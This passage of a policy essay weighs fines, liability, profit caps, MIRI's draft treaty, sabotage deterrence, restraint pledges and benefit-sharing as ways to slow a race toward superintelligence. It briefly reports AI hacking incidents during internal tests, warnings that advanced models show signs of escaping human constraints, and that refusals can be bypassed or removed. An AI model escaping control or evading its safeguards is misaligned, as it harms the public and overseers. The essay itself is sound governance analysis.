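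Fast growth makes these fines small relative to a company's current revenue. If Anthropic's revenue in every quarter of 2025 had matched the third quarter's, a fine in 2026 could reach only about $170 million, or 1 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A fine in 2027 could reach about $1.5 billion if its sales hold up. Neither fine would outweigh a project worth $50 billion, even if the company were certain to be caught. Losing access to European customers would be a much greater threat.

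Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that in December 2026 the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies over the hacking incidents. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers accidents during internal tests. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If those lawyers are right, the Commission must wait until a similar system is on the market before it can punish the kind of accident that most resembles a loss of control.

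### Limits on profit

While all of these measures charge a company for danger, a limit on profit reduces the winner's advantage. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and several colleagues, suggests that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In its illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on annual profits below 0.1 percent of world output (now roughly $120 billion), 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that.

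Under the windfall clause proposed by O'Keefe and his colleagues, a company whose profits reached 2 percent of world output, more than $2 trillion a year, would give away only about a tenth of them. It would have nearly as much reason to build advanced AI as it would without the clause. O'Keefe and his colleagues mainly wanted to share the benefits of AI, not discourage its development, and a low rate makes companies more willing to sign. Even so, no leading developer is known to have adopted the clause.

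In 2019 OpenAI tried a different limit by creating a company that could accept investors' money but capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Somebody who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to OpenAI's non-profit. The cap mattered only if OpenAI became extremely successful, so it did little to discourage ordinary commercial growth, and OpenAI released ChatGPT while it was in force.

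Investors later pressed OpenAI to change this structure. In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but could provide much less if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Altman argued that a cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did now that there were many competitors. That October OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue profit but must also consider a public purpose. Investors received ordinary shares with no cap, while the non-profit kept control and about 26 percent of the shares.

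A self-imposed limit is therefore hard to keep when a company needs money from investors who can invest elsewhere. A law could impose the same limit on every developer, but to stop the hypothetical project, it would have to take more than $45 billion of the $50 billion.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The nearest tested precedent is Europe's treatment of genetically modified (GM) crops. In the late 1990s many European shoppers refused GM food, and supermarkets removed it from their own brands. After 1998 the EU approved no new GM crop for cultivation until 2010, when it approved Amflora, a potato that the German chemical company BASF had developed for industrial starch.

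In January 2012 BASF announced it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina. A board member, Stefan Marcinowski, blamed a lack of acceptance among "the majority of consumers, farmers and politicians", according to DW's *Giving in?* (2012). BASF stopped developing products meant only for European farmers, including Amflora and a blight-resistant potato, as Spudman (2012) reports. The following year, Monsanto said it would withdraw its applications to grow new GM crops in the EU. It still sought to renew approval for its existing GM maize, grown mainly in Spain, and to sell Europeans GM crops grown elsewhere.

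Investment in Europe fell, but part of it moved. BASF cut its staff at the old headquarters from 157 to 11, closed two smaller sites with 63 jobs, and eliminated about 140 jobs in the region, according to eFeedLink (2012). It transferred many employees to the United States, Berlin and Belgium. Potato Business' *BASF to concentrate plant biotechnology activities on main markets in America* reports that BASF kept research going in Berlin and Ghent as well as North Carolina. The products that farmers could grow only in Europe had lost their market, but the company still wanted to develop GM crops for the Americas and Asia. The area planted with GM crops worldwide grew from about 170 million hectares in 2012 to about 190 million in 2019.

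The effects of consumers and regulators are hard to separate because BASF blamed both, and politicians were partly responding to the public. Nobody knows how much more the world would have invested in GM crops if Europe had welcomed them. The restrictions also weakened when a new technique appeared. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and EU governments agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most GM rules if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes, but they kept the stricter rules for older types of GM crop.

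Europeans who did not want GM crops in their fields largely avoided them, even though farmers elsewhere kept planting them. Keeping superintelligence development out of Europe alone would be much less useful, because a system that escaped human control in North Carolina would threaten Europe too. AI companies can also sell the same model almost everywhere, so losing European customers would reduce their profits without removing their incentive to build it.

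### Whether AI companies would move

Weil acknowledges that strict liability could drive developers to countries with weaker laws, but argues that they would still be liable for harm to people in countries with strict liability. Courts there may struggle to collect from a company with no local assets, so he wants treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. The EU can reach foreign developers more simply, because companies must follow its AI rules to sell to European customers, wherever they do their research.

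Moving a leading AI company would also be harder than moving 140 jobs. Data centres take years to build, and Anthropic has made long-term commitments for them. But new projects could start elsewhere, and the threat of relocation may persuade lawmakers to weaken a bill even if no company leaves.

These measures would put even less pressure on governments. Many governments are immune from lawsuits, and Weil points out that officials respond more to political incentives than to financial ones. If a state took over the race to superintelligence, higher costs for private companies would do little to stop it.

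### Burdens on safe uses

Penalties can also discourage useful products. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that American liability law alarmed insurers in the 1980s. Makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment could not afford insurance or could not get it. Small AI companies might have the same problem if courts treated every model as abnormally dangerous.

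Weil replies that liability discourages a product only if its expected harm is comparable to its benefits, which is when society should want caution. The argument is convincing if courts estimate harm correctly. If they often blame AI for injuries it did not cause, a medical tool that saves lives could become unprofitable while a reckless but lucky developer pays nothing. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying strict liability and compulsory insurance only to the most capable systems. They could also copy the American approach to vaccines, which compensates injured people from a fund financed by a small tax on each dose.

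Other researchers, including Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, would use liability mainly to fill gaps until regulators can set safety rules. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees, partly because developers know more than regulators about how to make their systems safe. Developers' greater knowledge is a good reason to let them choose their own precautions, but it doesn't help when a company cannot pay for the worst outcome.

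### Penalties that arrive too late

Court cases can take years, and AI could advance a great deal before the first judgment. Courts also cannot announce how they will decide future cases. Weil therefore wants legislatures to set the rules early, so that companies take expected damages into account before they train a model.

That would still not deter a company that expected superintelligence to make it too powerful for any court to punish, a concern that readers raised in response to Weil's summary. Insurance and taxes work better here because the company pays before any harm occurs, provided that somebody can estimate the danger. If near misses are rare, Weil would consider requiring official approval before a company could release a model, as the United States does for new drugs. The government could then withhold approval without having to put a price on the catastrophe.

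### What companies have changed so far

Lawsuits have probably changed some consumer products. In 2024 a mother sued Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, after her son's suicide. Other families sued too, and in November 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Regulators and lawmakers were also pressuring the company, so the lawsuits may not be the only cause.

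European rules have affected where some companies release their models. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new version of its Llama model from the EU because the rules were unpredictable, but it kept developing the model for other markets, much as BASF did with its crops.

No leading AI company is known to have abandoned a frontier model because of liability, insurance, taxes, fines or a limit on profit. Some may have quietly dropped a project for fear of being sued, just as the threat of sanctions may have kept some governments from starting a nuclear weapons programme. The training pauses and delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are poor evidence that financial pressure deters companies, because both companies attributed them to security failures and the speed of AI progress, and the EU had not fined either of them.

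## Changing what states gain from advanced AI

Taxes and lawsuits would do little to discourage a government that wants superintelligence for itself. Its potential gains depend largely on how other governments respond, and four kinds of proposal are meant to change that response.

In November 2025 MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would reward countries for stopping and penalise those that stay out. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang rely on a threat, since they expect states to disable any rival's project that might let the rival dominate them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways the United States could convince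 other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Benefit-sharing plans promise part of the winner's gains to countries that come second.

| Proposal | Change in payoffs | What governments must believe | What they must verify | Who could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement | Members share safe AI, outsiders lose chips and trade | Superintelligence is too dangerous to build, and the others will really stop | Chips, training runs and research | A member with a secret project, or an outsider that hosts researchers |
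| Threat of sabotage | A bid for dominance will probably fail | Rivals will notice the project and dare to disable it | Whether a data centre serves customers or trains a dangerous system | A government that hides its project |
| Restraint | Losing the race no longer threatens a country's survival | The leader will keep its word once it is much stronger | That the leader's AI will not help it attack, and that it has no secret systems | The leader, or its next government |
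| Benefit-sharing | Second place is worth more | The winner will still pay after winning | Deliveries, and what recipients do with them | A winner that keeps everything, or a recipient that keeps racing |

### Rewards for members, penalties for outsiders

The draft agreement would begin with the United States and China, which would each have a veto. Members could keep using existing AI, but they would ban any training run of more than 10^24 computing operations and monitor runs above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum. Owners would have to keep chips in a monitored facility if their combined power exceeded that of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The halt could last for decades.

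In a separate post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team explains how the treaty would attract members. Members would get access to shared computing for socially useful AI, and rich members would help poor ones pay for monitoring. Outsiders would get no advanced chips, and members would refuse to import their AI services. Without that import ban, companies in careless countries could undercut companies in careful ones, and the undercut companies would lobby their governments not to join. A country that kept working towards superintelligence would face sanctions and, eventually, attempts to disable its project.

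Withholding chips is a supply-side measure. The rewards and trade penalties are meant to reduce demand, much as the NPT offered peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. They should work best on countries that had little chance of building superintelligence anyway. A small country with few chips gives up little by joining and gains computing power it might not otherwise afford. The United States and China already have chips, so each would gain mainly from the other stopping. MIRI's researchers concede that the United States would give up its lead, and that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree.

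A halt by only one or two countries would not last. By one estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Inspectors could track chips more easily than ideas, because only a few companies make the best chips and training a leading model takes thousands of them. But better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would fall below the monitoring threshold within months, and after four years would take only about 1.2 × 10^22 operations (10^24/3^4).

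The draft would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, and inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect such research. This ban looks like the treaty's weakest point. At most tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, but a government could send some of them to a country outside the treaty, where their work would be much harder to detect than a data centre.

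The MIRI Technical Governance Team also describes how the agreement could collapse. If one country rushes to build superintelligence, others that doubt they can stop it in time may abandon the treaty and race too.

### The threat to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a voluntary halt to AI development would fail because the capabilities meant to trigger it, such as hacking, are ones that armed forces want. They expect fear to restrain governments instead. A rival that builds superintelligence may lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate other countries. Both possibilities give other governments a reason to disable the project first, preferably in secret but openly if necessary. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes relations between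 the leading powers.

Such a threat makes racing less attractive by making success less likely. Suppose a project costs a government 2 units and has a 50 percent chance of winning a prize worth 10. Its expected gain is 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. If rivals would disable the project with probability q, the gain falls to 5(1 − q) − 2, and the government should give up once q exceeds 60 percent. But if it thinks the prize is worth 100, it should give up only if q exceeds 96 percent. A government that expects superintelligence to bring it world domination is therefore the hardest to deter, although its rivals also have the most reason to carry out the threat.

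Researchers disagree about how likely rival governments would be to attack a state's data centres. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his colleagues at the high end of the estimates and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Attacking another nuclear-armed state's data centres could start a war, so a government might gamble that its rivals would hesitate.

Governments making the threat would also have to distinguish a project that aims at superintelligence from a data centre that runs chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the fear of an attack would lead governments to accept inspections. Covert sabotage that looks like an ordinary technical failure may avoid a crisis, but a government that blames its own engineers has no reason to expect sabotage of its next project.

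The three do not expect the standoff to last for decades. At best, it would allow time to develop reliable inspections, which MIRI's treaty would also need.

### Toner's case against nonproliferation

Terrorists are harder to deter than governments, so *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends keeping dangerous AI away from them altogether. Governments would track chips, and companies would guard their most capable models against theft and misuse.

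The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that AI could help terrorists but rejects nonproliferation as a long-term policy. The best models cost more to train every year, but any given ability gets cheaper soon after it appears. Work that needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

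She proposes preparing for an ability during the delay before it spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". Governments could help power and water companies improve their cybersecurity, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Delaying the open release of a dangerous model would lengthen the buffer. These preparations might also reduce demand, because an attack that will probably fail is less attractive.

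Toner's criticism applies only partly to superintelligence. She exempts controls on the most advanced systems, which still need enormous clusters, and thinks security features in chips might help verify an agreement between the United States and China. She is also much less confident that society could adapt to a loss of control. But a treaty that lasted for decades would face the problem she describes unless its ban on research stopped algorithms from improving.

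### Making defeat less frightening

Patell and Guest want to reduce the fear that might lead a government to attack. A government might think that powerful AI would give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning lasting power to get its way against everyone else, and might start a war or take more risks with its own AI to prevent this. If it believed the United States would leave it alone, it would have less to fear from coming second, and the winner's advantage, W, in Roussel and colleagues' model would fall.

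The promise is hard to believe because the United States would have to keep it after becoming strong enough to break it without risk to itself. A public pledge puts a country's reputation at stake, but a country that can dominate all others may care little about its reputation. A restrained president may also have an aggressive successor.

A government cannot reassure its rivals by spending money to prove its good intentions. Suppose a government expects to gain 20 from powerful AI if nobody attacks it first. A restrained government would pay up to 20 to reassure its rivals. An aggressive one expects to gain another 80 by dominating them, so it would pay up to 100 and could match any payment the restrained one would make.

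A better option is a deposit that the government loses only if it attacks. A deposit of more than 80 would make aggression unprofitable. Patell and Guest discuss such arrangements but consider them speculative. Powerful AI might also make a country so rich that a deposit that looks huge today would no longer matter to it.

The United States could also try to build AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Rivals would then have to verify that the systems they know about refuse and that there are no secret ones, each of which would be very difficult. Users still find ways around refusals, and anyone with a copy of the model can remove them cheaply. Rivals may also doubt that American companies are separate from the government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state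 power.

Even partial restraint could reassure a rival, though. Suppose the rival sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get one if it is, and a 50 percent chance that it would then use it to destroy other states. The total danger is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent. Persuading the rival to lower only the last figure to 20 percent reduces the danger to 5 percent, which might be enough to make war look like a bad idea. But such restraint would not reassure a government whose main fear is that the Americans will lose control of the AI they build.

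### Making second place worth more

Benefit-sharing offers the loser a gain as well as safety. One version is O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace". Another is an international laboratory that would develop advanced AI jointly, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics centre. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that policymakers have shown less interest in this idea than in a national project.

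Suppose that coming first is worth 100 to a country and coming second is worth 20. If the winner must hand over 30 to the loser, first place is worth 70 and second place 50, so the advantage of winning shrinks from 80 to 20. But suppose a country sees only a one-in-three chance that its rival would hand over the 30, and plans to hand over nothing if it wins itself. Winning is then worth 100 and losing is worth an average of 30, so the advantage of winning is still 70. As with a promise of restraint, the winner has to keep the promise to share even when it no longer needs anybody's cooperation.

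Sharing earlier would help, because countries could see whether the leader was delivering while they still had the means to race. What the leader shares also matters. Medicines and money make a country better off without helping it build superintelligence, while chips and advanced models could do both. A recipient could accept them and secretly continue its own project, so a generous plan would need inspections too.

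### "They don't want to die either"

All of these schemes would be easier to run if governments feared superintelligence itself. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that such governments would need little persuading, because "They don't want to die either." If superintelligence kills everyone no matter who builds it, no country would gain by building it first, and governments would keep a treaty and help enforce it for their own sake. The treaty could survive a few doubters, because even a leader who disagreed would have reason to hold back if the great powers made clear that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives.

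The reasoning is sound if leaders accept the premise. A government that was sure superintelligence would kill its own people would gain nothing by cheating, so other governments would have less need to monitor it.

But the argument depends on catastrophe being close to certain. The supplement concedes that a reckless state might gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. That gamble has a negative expected value only if the catastrophe is more than 19 times (0.95/0.05) as bad as winning is good. With the chances reversed, the expected value would be negative even if the catastrophe were only a tenth as bad as winning is good. MIRI's draft agreement reports that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10 percent, which is much closer to the 5 percent in the gamble than to certainty.

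Some leaders will doubt even that figure, since nobody can demonstrate the danger without taking the risk. Others may accept it but care more about the next election or about a rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* contrasts the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" with the caution of Arthur Compton, a Manhattan Project physicist. Before the first atomic test, Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A 10 percent risk is more than 30,000 times as high. A leader may also accept that superintelligence is dangerous but expect to win the race and control the result, as several founders of AI companies did.

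The supplement's example of North Korea offers limited reassurance. North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, but it built them despite sanctions from most of the world, and with superintelligence, building it may be enough to be fatal. A leader with nuclear weapons also knows what would follow an attack, while people still disagree about what superintelligence would do.

### What governments said and did in 2026

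Chinese institutions discussed the danger more openly than the White House did. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers described. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

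China is behind in the race, so it would benefit if such warnings persuaded the United States to slow down. But *Qiushi*'s intended readers are mainly party members, so the essay is better evidence of official thinking than a speech to foreigners would be. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering an AI system's whole life, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). This promise of new policy goes further than a warning, but safety standards would not necessarily slow the race.

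President Trump has dismissed the dangers of AI and emphasized what the winner stands to gain. Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026) reports that when the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September, he answered that whoever wins with AI wins. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the dire warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quotes him as saying that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT". He may worry in private, but his public statements give rival governments little reason to expect American restraint.

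On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The order kept the existing legal definition of AI but gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The new name could make the danger harder to explain, because voters who hear officials call chatbots "super intelligence" may wonder why anybody would want to ban it.

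The heads of five technology companies and OpenAI's president signed the White House accord the same day. Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence*, reports that the accord commits their companies to internal controls, independent assessments and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal enforcement. Independent assessments could reveal dangers that a company has missed, but they would make a dangerous project less profitable only if somebody acted on the results.

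On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed. The alerts could still be useful, because the incidents of 2026 seem to have influenced AI developers more than theoretical arguments had.

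Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He cannot compel them to do so.

None of these statements committed a government to spend less on advanced AI or to give up a project. The American accord and the planned Chinese standards concern how developers manage their systems, and would barely change how much a state gains from winning the race.
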